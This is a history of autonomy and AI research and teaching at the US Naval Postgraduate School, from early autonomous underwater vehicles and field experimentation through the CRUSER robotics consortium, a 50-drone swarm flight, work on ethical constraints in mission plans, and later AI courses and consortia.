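# A history of research and teaching on military autonomy and AI at the Naval Postgraduate School

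## The school and its work on robotic vehicles before 2011

The Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) in Monterey, California, is the US Navy's graduate university and a naval command. It awards master's and doctoral degrees to officers of the US armed forces, defence civilians and students from partner countries. According to *NPS History*, an account by the school's Dudley Knox Library, the Secretary of the Navy founded it on June 9, 1909 as a school of marine engineering at Annapolis, with ten officer students, two instructors and two attic rooms. Congress gave it the power to grant degrees in 1945. In December 1951 it moved to its present campus, a former luxury hotel in Monterey.

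The school is funded both directly and by sponsors who pay for particular research and teaching programmes. In fiscal year 2025 it had $126 million in direct funding, excluding military salaries, and about $94 million from sponsors. It relied more on sponsors at the end of the period this section covers. Sponsored spending was over $214 million in fiscal year 2010, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Sponsored Programs Annual Report / Fiscal Year 2010* (2010). Most of this money was military. Of the sponsored funds available in March 2010, 32% came from the Navy, 31% from the Department of Defense, 14% from the Department of Homeland Security and 6% from the National Science Foundation, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Research at NPS* (2010). The arrangement had critics inside the Navy, and after an inspection in June 2012 the Naval Inspector General called for processes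 to track both direct and sponsored funds from receipt to expenditure.

This way of paying for research strongly influences what people at NPS study. A professor who wants to build a vehicle or hire engineers needs a sponsor, and military sponsors usually want work on a military problem. Students then draw on the same projects for their theses. The school's *Sponsored Programs Research / Fiscal Year Annual Report 2011* (2011) described supplying "militarily relevant thesis topics" as the research programme's contribution to teaching. Students also influence the research, because many are officers who have met the problem themselves and will return to the service that has it. NPS reports more than 1,000 theses and capstone projects a year. It classed about a quarter of its sponsored research in 2020 as classified or restricted, so any history written from public documents has gaps.

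### Remote control, automation and autonomy

An unmanned system is a vehicle with no person aboard that operates in the air, on land, or on or under the sea. A person or a computer may steer it. Autonomy is a system's capacity to choose its actions within a task without step-by-step human direction, and it comes in degrees.

A small underwater vehicle can search a bay for mines under remote control, by fixed automation, or autonomously. Under remote control, a sailor in a boat watches the sonar picture sent through a cable and steers the vehicle. With fixed automation, the vehicle follows preprogrammed parallel lines and turns at the end of each one, whatever its sonar has detected. An autonomous vehicle can respond to an unexpected echo by leaving its line, inspecting the object from another side, and planning a new route over the ground it missed. In all three cases, people choose the bay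 and the task.

Autonomy is useful under water partly because a cable hampers the vehicle and sound carries very little data. *NPS Center for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle (AUV) Research 2003 Annual Report* (Kragelund, 2004) summarised tests in which a doctoral student, William Marr, controlled one of the school's vehicles by acoustic modem. Commands got through at 55 to 220 bits per second. At 1,200 bits per second, still a tiny fraction of what live video needs, the link's range was extremely limited.

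### Operations research and early AI

The oldest relevant field at NPS is operations research, the use of mathematics, statistics and simulation to improve military or business decisions. It grew out of the Second World War, when analysts worked on problems such as how to use weapons effectively and where to deploy forces. The Navy founded a curriculum in the subject in 1951 to preserve those wartime methods, according to the school's *Operations Analysis (360)*. The school's catalogue page *Department of Operations Research* describes the curriculum as the first such educational programme in the United States.

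Graduates of that programme advise human decision makers, but many of the questions they model, such as how to conduct a search or which target to select, are ones a designer must answer in software before a vehicle can work alone. Another link was Jeffrey Kline, a retired Navy captain who joined the operations research faculty in 2005 and was directing the school's robotics consortium by 2012.

Artificial intelligence came to the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) through computer science. Neil Rowe, who still teaches there, joined the faculty in 1983 and Robert McGhee in 1986, according to the school's catalogue page *Department of Computer Science*. In a thesis supervised by McGhee, *A Computer Simulation Study of Rule-Based Control of an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, MacPherson (1988) studied a vehicle controlled by explicit rules, which people write to specify what the machine should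 do in each kind of situation. The thesis accompanied research that NPS funded and a Navy weapons centre oversaw.

### The underwater vehicles

By then the school had started building its own vehicles. In 1987 faculty from mechanical engineering, computer science and electrical engineering began working together to support the Navy's plans to clear mines covertly with robots. Their first vehicle, AUV I, was a small, remote-controlled submersible.

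In *Research on Autonomous Underwater Vehicles at the Naval Postgraduate School* (1992), Healey, McGhee and colleagues defined an autonomous underwater vehicle as an untethered one with enough on-board intelligence to perceive unplanned situations and act on them. Anthony Healey, a mechanical engineer, led the work. The team tested their vehicle, AUV II, in the school's swimming pool. It was seven feet long and weighed about 380 pounds. Before a run, a planning program on a separate computer worked out a series of way points, which the team loaded into the vehicle. AUV II traced a figure of eight while staying three feet above the pool floor. When its forward sonar measured 25 feet to the end wall, it made a hard turn to starboard.

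By the distinctions above, this was fixed automation with an added reflex. Healey and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet fully defined the software that would decide whether to dodge an obstacle, slow down or manoeuvre around it gradually.

The best-documented vehicle is the Phoenix. It may well be AUV II under a later name, since the two match closely in size and layout and Kragelund counted only three vehicles built at the school. *The Phoenix Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, a chapter that the computer scientist Don Brutzman wrote with Healey and other colleagues for a 1998 book on mobile robots, describes it as a machine for student research in shallow water. It could run for 90 to 120 minutes at up to two knots, and its design depth was 20 feet. The team chose mapping shallow-water minefields as their main goal because they thought a single clear mission would help a large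 group settle design trade-offs and know when it had succeeded.

Decisions aboard the Phoenix passed through three layers of software. Byrnes (1993), in *The Rational Behavior Model*, a doctoral dissertation at the school, had set out the design, and Brutzman and colleagues explained it by comparison with a submarine's crew:

- The strategic level corresponds to the commanding officer. It holds the mission plan and determines which phase comes next.
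- The tactical level corresponds to the officer of the deck, who turns the captain's orders into individual commands. Separate programs assist with navigation, sonar analysis and route planning. If sonar shows an obstacle across the route, the vehicle works out a way round at this level.
- The execution level corresponds to the sailors on watch. It converts each command into settings for the propellers, fins and thrusters, and it has to do so on a strict clock, because a late correction can mean a lost vehicle.

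If the tactical level stopped receiving commands from the strategic level, it aborted the mission. The designers built the execution level to keep working without the other two. The naval analogy also helped in practice, because many of the students writing the code were officers who already knew how such duties are divided at sea.

The team built several interchangeable versions of the strategic level, the top level of the Phoenix's control system. How much autonomy the vehicle had depended on which version it used. One reasoned from logical rules during the mission, while another followed a fixed script.

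Testing was the main difficulty because engineers can barely observe a robot under water, and communicating with it is even harder. The team therefore built a simulated ocean in which the vehicle's actual software received realistic responses from modelled water and sonar. They rehearsed missions there before repeating them in the water. Healey told Mansfield, a writer at the school, that his group was the first to verify a three-level control design by experiment. That claim is hard to assess, and Brutzman and colleagues themselves noted that many other robots used similar designs. The results Brutzman and colleagues reported came from simple missions. According to Kragelund, most of the vehicle's operations took place in test tanks on campus.

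The work moved out to sea with ARIES, which became fully operational in 2000 and made regular runs in Monterey Bay. The vehicle was about three metres long, weighed about 225 kilograms, and could travel at 3.5 knots for up to four hours. Its designers meant it to relay data from other machines, by collecting the data under water by acoustic modem and then surfacing to pass it on by radio. It did this with readings from an underwater sensor during a large oceanographic experiment in August 2003. A student who tried to steer ARIES on the surface by varying the thrust of its two propulsion motors concluded that waves limited the method. *AUVFEST 05 Quick Look Report of NPS Activities*, by Healey, Horner and colleagues, records that ARIES demonstrated separate stages of a system for detecting and avoiding obstacles at Keyport, Washington, in June 2005.

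By early 2004 the centre had also bought a REMUS, a commercial survey vehicle, with a grant from the Office of Naval Research. According to Kragelund, the centre had produced more than 120 theses and dissertations since 1987. These are probably a fairer measure of its work than the vehicles, since its stated first purpose was to educate officers.

### The centres in place by 2011

The robotics consortium that the Navy authorised at NPS in February 2011 built on several existing groups. Englehorn (2012) named three of them as the consortium's infrastructure in its annual report, *Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER)*.

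One was the underwater group, by now the Center for Autonomous Vehicle Research (CAVR), whose work had expanded well beyond submersibles. Oros (2014), in *A Brief History of the NPS Field Experimentation Program*, listed among the group's equipment an unmanned boat, the SeaFox, and several kinds of aircraft, including six ScanEagle drones. Another was the Center for Network Innovation and Experimentation (CENETIX), which Alex Bordetsky directed from its founding in 2004. Its researchers worked on radio networks that organise themselves as units move, and on controlling unmanned vehicles through them. The third was Seaweb, an acoustic network. In describing the existing groups, Englehorn mentioned a programme of sea trials with Singapore, run jointly with the Office of Naval Research, but gave little further detail.

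The MOVES Institute (modelling, virtual environments and simulation) worked on simulation. It existed by early 2004, when Brutzman held a post there. The computer science catalogue lists master's and doctoral degrees in the field, a laboratory for virtual and augmented environments, and another for connecting military simulations to command systems.

NPS also had its own aircraft unit, the Center for Interdisciplinary Remotely Piloted Aircraft Studies (CIRPAS), which began as an Office of Naval Research concept in 1993. Its most lasting contribution to the school's robotics may have been a drone airfield at Camp Roberts, a California National Guard base two hours south of Monterey. In 1997 a Pentagon office gave CIRPAS $750,000 to convert a dirt strip there into the airfield. The site suited outdoor trials because it had restricted airspace overhead and military ranges around it.

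### Field experimentation, from STAN to JIFX

Field experimentation means trying prototypes outdoors under conditions like those of real operations, with military users present. David Netzer, the dean of research, started the field experimentation programme at NPS in 2002. The first trials came from a thesis by a Navy lieutenant, Joseph Butner, on whether small drones could help naval special forces rescue a downed pilot.

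In January 2003 the effort became a partnership with US Special Operations Command. Three more students, one from the Army and two from the Air Force, had proposed the Surveillance and Target Acquisition Network, or STAN, which would link soldiers, vehicles, sensors and aircraft by voice, data and video. The name honoured Stanley Harriman, an Army warrant officer killed by fire from an American gunship in Afghanistan in 2002. Seven STAN events were held between mid-2003 and August 2004, and the command then took the work into two of its own programmes. From November 2004 the trials continued as TNT, at first short for Tactical Network Topology and later for Tactical Network Testbed.

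Companies brought equipment, often modified commercial products, and NPS designed the experiments. Special operators tried the equipment and said what was wrong with it, and the company brought a revised version to a later event. After several years of these trials, CENETIX chose one firm's product, Wave Relay, as the permanent air-to-ground network at Camp Roberts. Wave Relay is a mesh network, in which each radio passes on traffic for the others.

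In one trial off San Clemente Island, California, in February 2008, CAVR researchers, a Navy special boat team and two companies launched a ScanEagle drone from one fast patrol boat and recovered it aboard another on the first attempt. They also set up a Wave Relay network joining the drone, the boats, the unmanned SeaFox and units ashore. They then aimed to find and follow a moving vessel with the drone's camera and send the vessel's position to the SeaFox. The SeaFox steered itself to the target and began a horseshoe-shaped pass around the vessel's sides and stern, while people elsewhere on the network could point the SeaFox's camera remotely.

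TNT cost about $28 million over ten years. By Oros's figures, Special Operations Command, the intended user, contributed only about 18% of the funding. About 51% came from congressional earmarks, which are sums that legislators set aside for named projects. NPS had sought this money through the office of Sam Farr, a California congressman. The faculty and students largely devised the programme and then sought funding for it, rather than studying what a military sponsor had ordered.

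Oros counted roughly 1,100 experiments between 2007 and 2013 and more than 200 papers and theses over the programme's life. These figures come from a history that NPS funded and the programme's director reviewed. Oros named some technologies that improved through the trials but did not count how many entered service.

The earmarks stopped after fiscal year 2010, and TNT ended in June 2013. Its successor, Joint Interagency Field Experimentation (JIFX), had begun in 2012 with money from the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security. JIFX opened the quarterly events at Camp Roberts to all the military's combatant commands, civilian agencies and disaster-relief organisations. It was also kept separate from procurement. "People at JIFX are participants, not vendors," its director, Ray Buettner, told Schehl (2018) in *JIFX Continues to Help DOD, Academia Explore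 Limits of New Technology*. At the August 2018 event Schehl covered, a team from Carnegie Mellon University was training a drone to recognise a crashed helicopter it had not seen before and to keep track of it while moving. Several dozen NPS students came to watch, the first time the programme had formally included students without their own experiments. The series continues, and the Naval Postgraduate School's *Joint Interagency Field Experimentation 27-1* page lists an event for November 2, 2026.

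## Unmanned systems and the 2011 robotics consortium

In February 2011 Robert Work, then Under Secretary of the Navy, directed NPS to create a community across the Department of Defense to exchange results from research and experiments on unmanned systems. The school responded by creating the Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER), which it says began with seven members. CRUSER started work in March and launched publicly on March 31 at a research fair in the campus rose garden.

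NPS had plenty of robotics work by then, but the groups worked largely apart. Timothy Chung, CRUSER's director of research and education, had modest hopes at first. He said in the Naval Postgraduate School's *CRUSER Brings Together Robotics and Unmanned Systems at NPS* that even meeting regularly for coffee would be more than researchers were then doing.

### Charter and money

The word "consortium" suggests an alliance of institutions. In practice CRUSER was an ordinary NPS research project with a broader charter than most, as Englehorn explained in the 2012 annual report. Its director reported to the dean of research, and a board drawn mainly from the school's warfare chairs advised on what the fleet needed. It had four goals:

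- to supply ideas for using unmanned systems, both for operations and for technical research;
- to run experiments that evaluate those ideas;
- to offer a venue for Navy-wide education in unmanned systems;
- to offer a forum across the Department of Defense for joint education, research and experimentation.

CRUSER's motto was "From technical to ethical, from concept generation to experimentation", and its early grants covered a similarly wide range. In fiscal year 2012, eight faculty members received small grants to start a line of research. One project examined whether Global Hawk drones could observe typhoons in the western Pacific, where the United States flew no regular crewed reconnaissance. Another tried to calculate the full cost of a surveillance drone, including the bandwidth, data storage and intelligence staff that ordinary estimates left out. CRUSER also paid for part of the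 underwater network trials with Singapore.

The 2012 report set out the funding CRUSER expected over six years. The *Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research FY15 Annual Report* (Englehorn, 2015) gave lower figures for three of those years.

| Fiscal year | Expected in 2012 | Listed in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 2012 | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
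| 2013 | $3 million | $2.3 million |
| 2014 | $5 million | $4.5 million |
| 2015 | $5 million | $4.375 million |
| 2016 | $5 million | $5 million (anticipated) |

The 2015 list is still headed "funding expectation", but it marks only the 2016 figure as anticipated, so the earlier figures are probably what CRUSER received. If so, CRUSER received about $12.8 million in its first five years, about $1.8 million less than planned. That was a small part of the school's research funding. Even the $4.5 million listed for 2014 equals about 2% of the sponsor money NPS spent in 2010.

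### Membership

CRUSER had just over 800 members in September 2012, reached 1,000 in February 2013 and had just over 2,500 by September 2015. Its members came from the armed forces, other government bodies, universities and companies.

When the consortium's thousandth member signed up, the Naval Postgraduate School invited anyone else interested in joining to send an email. Members received a monthly newsletter and could attend monthly meetings in person, by telephone or by video. After the 2012 research fair, members included secondary school pupils and their teachers.

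The count is therefore reasonable evidence that many people wanted to hear about unmanned systems, but it shows little else, because it counts a professor running sea trials the same as someone who never opened the newsletter. CRUSER's use of its grants is a better guide to its effect.

### From workshop to field trial

CRUSER organised much of its work in what it called innovation threads. A thread took an idea from a workshop to an outdoor test over about two years:

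1. **Concept workshop.** Teams of officer students and early-career engineers spent several days inventing uses for unmanned systems, usually in September. They then presented their best ideas.
2. **Selection.** CRUSER's leaders picked ideas to pursue, considering how mature the technology was and whether anyone could demonstrate it.
3. **Technical meeting.** The following spring, researchers proposed ways to make the chosen ideas work, at an event known as the Technical Continuum, or TechCon.
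4. **Seed money.** CRUSER funded some of the proposals. Its call for fiscal year 2015 offered $75,000 to $150,000 each.
5. **Field trial.** Researchers tested the result, often at Camp Roberts alongside the school's other field experiments.

In the second thread, participants produced more than 40 concepts. CRUSER's leaders chose seven areas from them, and four proposals received funding for experiments in fiscal year 2014. By September 2015, the workshops had generated nearly 500 concepts.

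Competition for the grants as a whole was much weaker. For fiscal year 2015, faculty requested over $4.7 million in 43 proposals, and CRUSER funded 38 of them with $3.3 million. Some of this money went to groups that predated CRUSER, including the underwater vehicle centre. In February 2015, the centre's Noel Du Toit and Douglas Horner sent robots under the ice of a Canadian lake to practise navigating without GPS.

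In 2012 CRUSER expected three ideas from the first workshop to reach field trials the next year, but the 2015 report put the number at two. One of the three was "digital semaphore", in which a ship would display QR codes for a distant camera to read, so that an enemy would be less likely to intercept the message. In early tests, the camera needed at least six by six pixels for each small square of the code. Don Brutzman, the computer scientist who had worked on the Phoenix submersible, still had a CRUSER grant for optical signalling in 2015.

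### The swarm of 50 aircraft

The aerial combat swarm is the best-documented idea to come through a thread. After the September 2011 workshop, CRUSER's leaders chose defence against drones as one of five areas for further work. At the first TechCon, in May 2012, Chung presented a scheme for defeating a swarm of attacking drones with "aerial battle bots". A plan followed to hold a live contest by 2015, with 50 aircraft on each side.

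Swarms are attractive because they can overwhelm a defender who could easily deal with one or two aircraft. In the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015), Chung compared the defender's position to playing tennis against a class of ten-year-olds.

Chung's group, the Advanced Robotic Systems Engineering Laboratory (ARSENL), opened in June 2012. It flew 12 aircraft together in February 2015, 20 in May and 30 in July, the most its flight clearance then allowed. Chung told KAZU (2015), a public radio station, that he believed the flight of 30 was a world record. On August 27, 2015, the team flew 50 together at Camp Roberts.

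Chung, Clement and colleagues (2016), in *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, described the aircraft and how they coordinated in flight. Each was a foam flying wing 1.45 metres across, weighing 2.5 kilograms and built mostly from hobby parts, with a target cost of $1,000 or less. An autopilot kept it flying, and a second computer, about as powerful as a smartphone, handled cooperation with the others. Every aircraft broadcast its position over Wi-Fi ten times a second and used the messages it received to keep its own record of where the others were. When one aircraft followed another, its second computer repeatedly gave the autopilot a new point to fly towards.

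Much of the difficulty was in preparing and launching the aircraft. A battery lasted about 50 minutes, so the last aircraft had to take off well before the first needed to land. Checking each aircraft took 20 minutes, so preparing 50 one after another would have taken over 16 hours. The team automated many of the checks, ran three preparation stations at once and built an electric launcher. On the day of the flight they prepared 68 aircraft, expecting about a quarter to be unfit, and launched one every 33.5 seconds on average. One began to behave oddly and a person had to land it manually, so the team launched a fifty-first. All 50 were aloft together for nearly 9 minutes and 45 seconds.

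People made the mission decisions. They divided the aircraft into two groups of 25, gave each aircraft its own altitude, and decided when a group should start a manoeuvre and when it should land. Of the two operators, one sent commands to whole groups while the other watched for faults. This was an important change, because the team had found that operators using conventional controls could not cope with more than five or six aircraft at once. The two operators do not include the technicians or the crews who launched and recovered the aircraft.

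The aircraft made narrower choices. When an operator ordered a group to play follow-the-leader, each aircraft compared the altitudes it had received and treated the highest one as the leader. The followers then used the leader's broadcast position to work out where to fly. In the flights of 20 and 30 aircraft, Englehorn noted, the leaders flew a programmed course that the followers did not know in advance. This counts as autonomy under the definition used earlier, but only to a limited degree, and Chung spoke of "limited decisions".

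The flight showed that a small team could launch, coordinate and recover 50 cheap aircraft, but it provided very little evidence about combat because there was no opponent and nothing to find or attack. The aircraft avoided collisions largely because people had assigned them altitudes 15 metres apart. Chung and colleagues listed collision avoidance, searching and pursuit among subjects for continuing and future research. Their published measurements of formation flying came from a stretch with 20 aircraft. Radio contact was noticeably poorer between the two groups of 25 than within them. KAZU also cited high winds, limited battery power, air traffic rules and privacy as obstacles to wider use.

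ARSENL later flew swarms against each other. The Naval Postgraduate School reported that the first contest, at Camp Roberts, involved researchers from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, who had flown a 30-drone swarm in May 2016. The school's *ARSENL Team Advances Team vs. Team Swarm Research* records a successful test of ten aircraft against ten. The test was a fifth of the size planned in 2012, though it was arguably a harder technical problem than flying 50 aircraft that cooperate.

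Another CRUSER grant funded a search for faults in swarm plans before anyone flew them. Kristin Giammarco, a systems engineer, used Monterey Phoenix, a modelling method that generates every sequence of events a design permits, up to a set size. In a model of swarm operations, she found sequences in which drones took off without permission from mission control or landed before they were told to. Three NPS courses were using Monterey Phoenix by 2015.

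### Courses, theses and the RoboDojo

CRUSER taught mostly through existing departments' courses. The 2015 annual report lists about 20 courses and class projects, from an introduction to unmanned systems to the mathematics of search. Some focused on unmanned vehicles, while others treated them as one element of a larger military problem. For example, a team in the systems engineering analysis programme studied how surface ships could find targets beyond the horizon, and recommended that the Navy explore modestly sized drones for the purpose by 2025.

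In 2012 CRUSER planned to study and propose an interdisciplinary degree in unmanned systems. It now advertises a graduate certificate in robotics engineering.

The 2015 report also lists more than 40 theses and team projects that CRUSER members had mentored in roughly a year. Some of the theses dealt directly with CRUSER's research, such as one on how a person might steer a robotic swarm, while others were less closely related, such as one on the energy needs of a Marine rifle platoon. CRUSER paid for 65 student trips that year, many of them to field trials, and required students to report back at a monthly meeting. For an officer who would soon return to the fleet, a week of trying to make a prototype work may have been as useful as the thesis.

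The RoboDojo, a campus makerspace with 3D printers, a laser cutter and electronics, opened on July 9, 2015. It was for everyone from beginners to expert researchers, and students from any department can learn to build things there. It held seven workshops in its first summer, some of them for students and their children together. One student used the laser cutter to make a linear motor for a thesis, to demonstrate some of the mechanics of a rail gun.

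### The robo-ethics events

CRUSER held its first large event on ethics, *Robo-Ethics: Rhetoric vs. Reality*, at the Pentagon on January 25 and 26, 2012. More than 100 people attended, including engineers, military lawyers, historians, ethicists and serving officers. The four panels covered whether robots were changing war fundamentally, the law of armed conflict, the morality of killing without personal risk, and who is to blame when a robot does harm. According to Englehorn, participants were particularly concerned about future policy on fully autonomous systems, the influence of budgets, and whether commanders would be willing to use such weapons. Most survey respondents thought the event worthwhile.

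At the April 2015 event, CRUSER took nearly the opposite approach and asked three teams of junior officers, one in Monterey and two in San Diego, to imagine the future battlefield without the constraints of policy, law or ethics. The organisers left out lawyers and ethicists because they thought later discussions of law and ethics would be better informed if they started from what officers wanted robots to do.

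This has some merit, since rules written without knowledge of military needs tend to be poor. But a group that has already decided what it wants may treat the law as an obstacle to work around. CRUSER also funded an academic conference on just war theory, planned for Monterey that October. Several of the 37 papers chosen from over 90 submissions concerned responsibility for autonomous weapons.

### Writing ethical constraints into a mission

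Brutzman led a more technical project on the same problem, with CRUSER money from fiscal year 2012. His colleagues included Duane Davis, the retired Robert McGhee and the ethicist George Lucas. They argued that a robot does not need a moral philosophy of its own. People already use rules of engagement to limit when and how military units may use force, and the team proposed adding similar limits to the plans that robots follow. They built on the Phoenix's three-level control design, in which the top level holds the mission plan.

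The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* includes a search for a sailor who has fallen overboard among its example missions. A planner would first write the drone's orders as a series of tasks, such as flying to the area, searching it and returning, and specify what the drone should do next if each task succeeds or fails. The planner would then attach constraints to individual tasks. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, by Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, gives no-fly zones, time limits and the need for permission as examples.

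The orders use a formal vocabulary, so software can check them before launch and might find, for instance, that the search area lies entirely inside a no-fly zone. Because the plan has a limited number of branches, people can also rehearse all of them in simulation. During the mission, the drone starts a task only if that task's constraints are satisfied. The long-term objective, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, is to show that no technological limit prevents people from applying to robots the same kind of ethical constraints that already apply to humans.

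Consistent orders can still lead to a terrible result because the checks cover only the orders, not the robot's perception. If the software mistakes a lifeboat for a hostile craft, a rule against attacking lifeboats will not protect the people aboard. The permission requirement partly addresses this problem. A commander can let the vehicle search and report on its own but require a person to confirm what it has found before it does anything dangerous. Brutzman and colleagues argued that people could supervise robots this way without constant communications.

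That seems right for missions with a few critical moments and a working radio link at each. If the link fails, a vehicle that needs permission has to wait or abandon the task. This is safer, but it gives up some of the independence that made the vehicle useful. The evidence so far is also limited, because the project summary refers only to demonstrations in tests and simulation, with field experiments still to come.

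### CRUSER after 2015

CRUSER kept its basic method as its directors changed. Ray Buettner had replaced Jeffrey Kline, the first director, by 2015, and Brian Bingham was director in 2019. Competition for its funding also became much stiffer. For fiscal year 2021, faculty submitted 44 proposals, almost the same number as six years earlier, but asked for more than $7 million, according to *Navy Funds New Research in Robotics, Autonomous Systems* (2020). Carl Oros, then the associate director, said that CRUSER could not fund all the good proposals.

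The subjects that year included swarms, underwater acoustics, defence against drones, and trust between people and machines. CRUSER had chosen the themes in discussion with its sponsor, the Office of Naval Research. Commander Kathleen Giles, who received a grant to work on teams of autonomous vehicles, said seed money helped small groups develop their research towards topics that larger defence sponsors wanted. CRUSER thus gave faculty some freedom to experiment within the school's existing sponsor-led system.

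CRUSER is still running, with about 3,000 members, and is funded by the same office. The Naval Postgraduate School's *About the Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER)* credits its researchers with submitting 45 patents and delivering "100 UAV solutions to the fleet" over more than 13 years. These figures are hard to assess because a patent submission may not lead to a patent or a product, and a "solution" could be anything from an aircraft in regular service to software that one unit tried.

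CRUSER kept "unmanned systems" in its name but came to describe its field as "intelligent autonomous systems". The newer term emphasises what the software can decide rather than the absence of a crew. By late 2023 the Chief of Naval Research was giving awards under the new label to two NPS students every six months, one for science or engineering and one for operational research, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. One of the winning theses that December was about how a spacecraft with only intermittent information could avoid interception by another.

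## Artificial intelligence as a subject of its own

The projects described so far used AI mostly in vehicles, for example to help a submersible plan a route or a drone follow a leader. Between 2018 and 2023 NPS began to treat AI as a separate subject, with uses in logistics, intelligence and management as well as robotics.

CRUSER hosted an early discussion of the change on February 27, 2018, when Brett Vaughan, a senior official in the Navy's information warfare office, spoke about the Navy's future with AI. *CRUSER Examines the Navy's Future With Artificial Intelligence* (Dionne, 2018) reports that Vaughan thought the Navy was a leader in AI science but weak at applying it, because most of the work stayed in laboratories. He called the Navy "a linear organization chasing an exponential goal" and warned that it would fail if it paid for AI the way it paid for ships and aircraft. These criticisms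 applied to AI in general, not specifically to robots. Groups such as CRUSER could help by connecting the Navy with industry and universities.

The school's teaching changed in the same way. In autumn 2019 the school first ran a lecture course described in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Harnessing AI* (2019). One of the 20 lectures was on robotics, and CRUSER's director, Brian Bingham, gave it.

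### The intelligent systems consortium

In October 2020 NPS announced the Consortium for Intelligent Systems Education and Research (CISER), a group of 60 faculty members led by Peter Denning. Denning, known since the 1960s for a method of managing computer memory, had come to NPS in 2002 to chair its computer science department. "Intelligent systems" meant AI, machine learning and data science, according to Chagoya (2020), in *Naval Postgraduate School Data Science, AI Certificate Programs Support Workforce Development*. The term therefore included software unrelated to vehicles.

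Hoag (2020) reported in *New Navy Intelligent Systems Consortium Links Field Experts and Research Opportunities* that CISER had started with seed money from the school and was looking for outside sponsors. CISER planned to work with companies on a list of "grand challenges". One was adversarial AI, the study of attacks that trick a learning system, such as pieces of tape that make a driverless car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Another was human-machine teaming, dividing a task so that people and machines each do the part they are better at. The list also included trustworthy AI, hidden underwater communications and a "completely observable ocean".

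Denning also wanted CISER to keep expectations realistic. Twice since the 1950s, sponsors had funded researchers who made large promises, then cut funding when the results fell short. The periods after these cuts are known as "AI winters", and Denning feared that the enthusiasm of 2020 would lead to a third.

NPS carried out most of the teaching plans. A data science certificate already existed when CISER began. A second certificate, in AI for military use, was due to start in early 2021 and became a regular programme. NPS's *Artificial Intelligence for Military Use Certificate* describes four courses taken remotely over 12 months, with no programming and no technical background required beyond high-school algebra. The programme is meant to help people make good decisions about buying and using AI.

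The school still offers the certificate, now called the *Graduate Certificate in Super (formerly Artificial) Intelligence for Military Use*. Its first course is "Harnessing Super Intelligence". President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in September 2026, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) reported that the Navy imposed the change in October.

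No clear public record shows whether CISER found outside sponsors, held the "provocative speaker series" it had planned, or made progress on its grand challenges. The U.S. Navy's news page for the consortium lists only two stories, both from late 2020, and one is about CRUSER's grants. CISER's website did host an informal weekly discussion group for officers, academics and company staff. Colonel Randy Pugh, the senior Marine at NPS, wrote in the school's *Naval Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Coalition of the Willing* that the group had no boss, charter or power to assign work.

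The Naval Postgraduate School's *Dr. Peter Denning Retires, Leaving a Powerful Legacy in Computing, AI, Innovation* credits CISER with laying the foundations for the AI Task Force, which has coordinated AI work across the campus since 2025. The task force probably took over most of CISER's role, but the NPS Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* page still lists CISER as a school organisation.

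### The Harnessing AI lectures

The Harnessing AI course has a longer public record than the consortium. It aims to teach the principles and limits of AI systems and the benefits and risks of using them in military operations, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence*. Any student can take it pass-fail for credit, and anyone can watch the recordings. A session has a five-minute introduction, a half-hour lecture and 15 minutes of questions.

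In February 2022 the school released a second version, with 22 lectures by 18 faculty members. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center used the materials in its own teaching. In *HAI 2.0* (Weston, 2022), Denning said that hype about AI was "not safe for the national defense" because it led planners to expect more than the technology could deliver.

Version 4.0 followed in winter 2026, around the time Denning retired from the school. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Harnessing AI (HAI 4.0)* (2026) lists 21 lectures, with new ones on military intelligence, wargaming and targeting. In the targeting lecture, Pugh describes how AI is speeding up every step from finding a target to assessing the damage, and what remains for human judgement. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, come up in several lectures, but no lecture is devoted to them.

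### Denning's scale of learning machines

Denning and a retired colleague, Ted Lewis, developed a scale that groups AI machines by what they can learn. *An AI Learning Hierarchy* (Denning and Lewis, 2024) presents its current form. They rank a machine higher in learning power if it can master, within a reasonable time, tasks that a lower-ranked machine could not learn.

| Level | Category | Source of its abilities | Example |
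|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic automation | A designer fixes its function | An FM radio locking on to a station |
| 1 | Rule-based systems | People write logical rules | Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| 2 | Supervised learning | Training on examples with the right answers attached | Face recognition |
| 3 | Unsupervised learning | Grouping data by similarity, without given answers | AutoClass, which sorted telescope observations |
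| 4 | Generative AI | Training on vast amounts of text to predict the next word | ChatGPT |
| 5 | Reinforcement learning | Trial and error, with rewards for success | AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go |
| 6 | Human-machine interaction | Combining human judgement with machine computation | Chess teams of a person and a program |
| 7 | Aspirational AI | Unknown | None: machines that think, understand or feel |

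Denning's course refers to seven categories, presumably levels 1 to 7, because machines at level 0 do not learn. An FM radio adjusts itself to hold a signal, but the adjustments never give it a new function. A face recogniser changes its internal connections during training and can then name people whose faces no programmer described to it.

Learning in this sense is different from autonomy. A face recogniser learns but chooses no actions. The Phoenix submersible had a modest form of autonomy because it could find its way round an obstacle, but it did so using methods its programmers had written in advance. An officer therefore has to ask how much a new system decides for itself, and also whether its behaviour came from rules that someone can read or from training that nobody can fully inspect.

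The scale works better as a list of techniques than as a ladder. ChatGPT belongs at level 4, but Denning and Lewis note that its makers also used reinforcement learning, from level 5, to improve its answers. Level 6 describes a way of using machines rather than a way for them to learn. A reader made a similar complaint about the first version in American Scientist's *Hierarchy of Learning* (2020), asking why systems of many interacting agents needed their own level when machines at lower levels could also take input from several agents.

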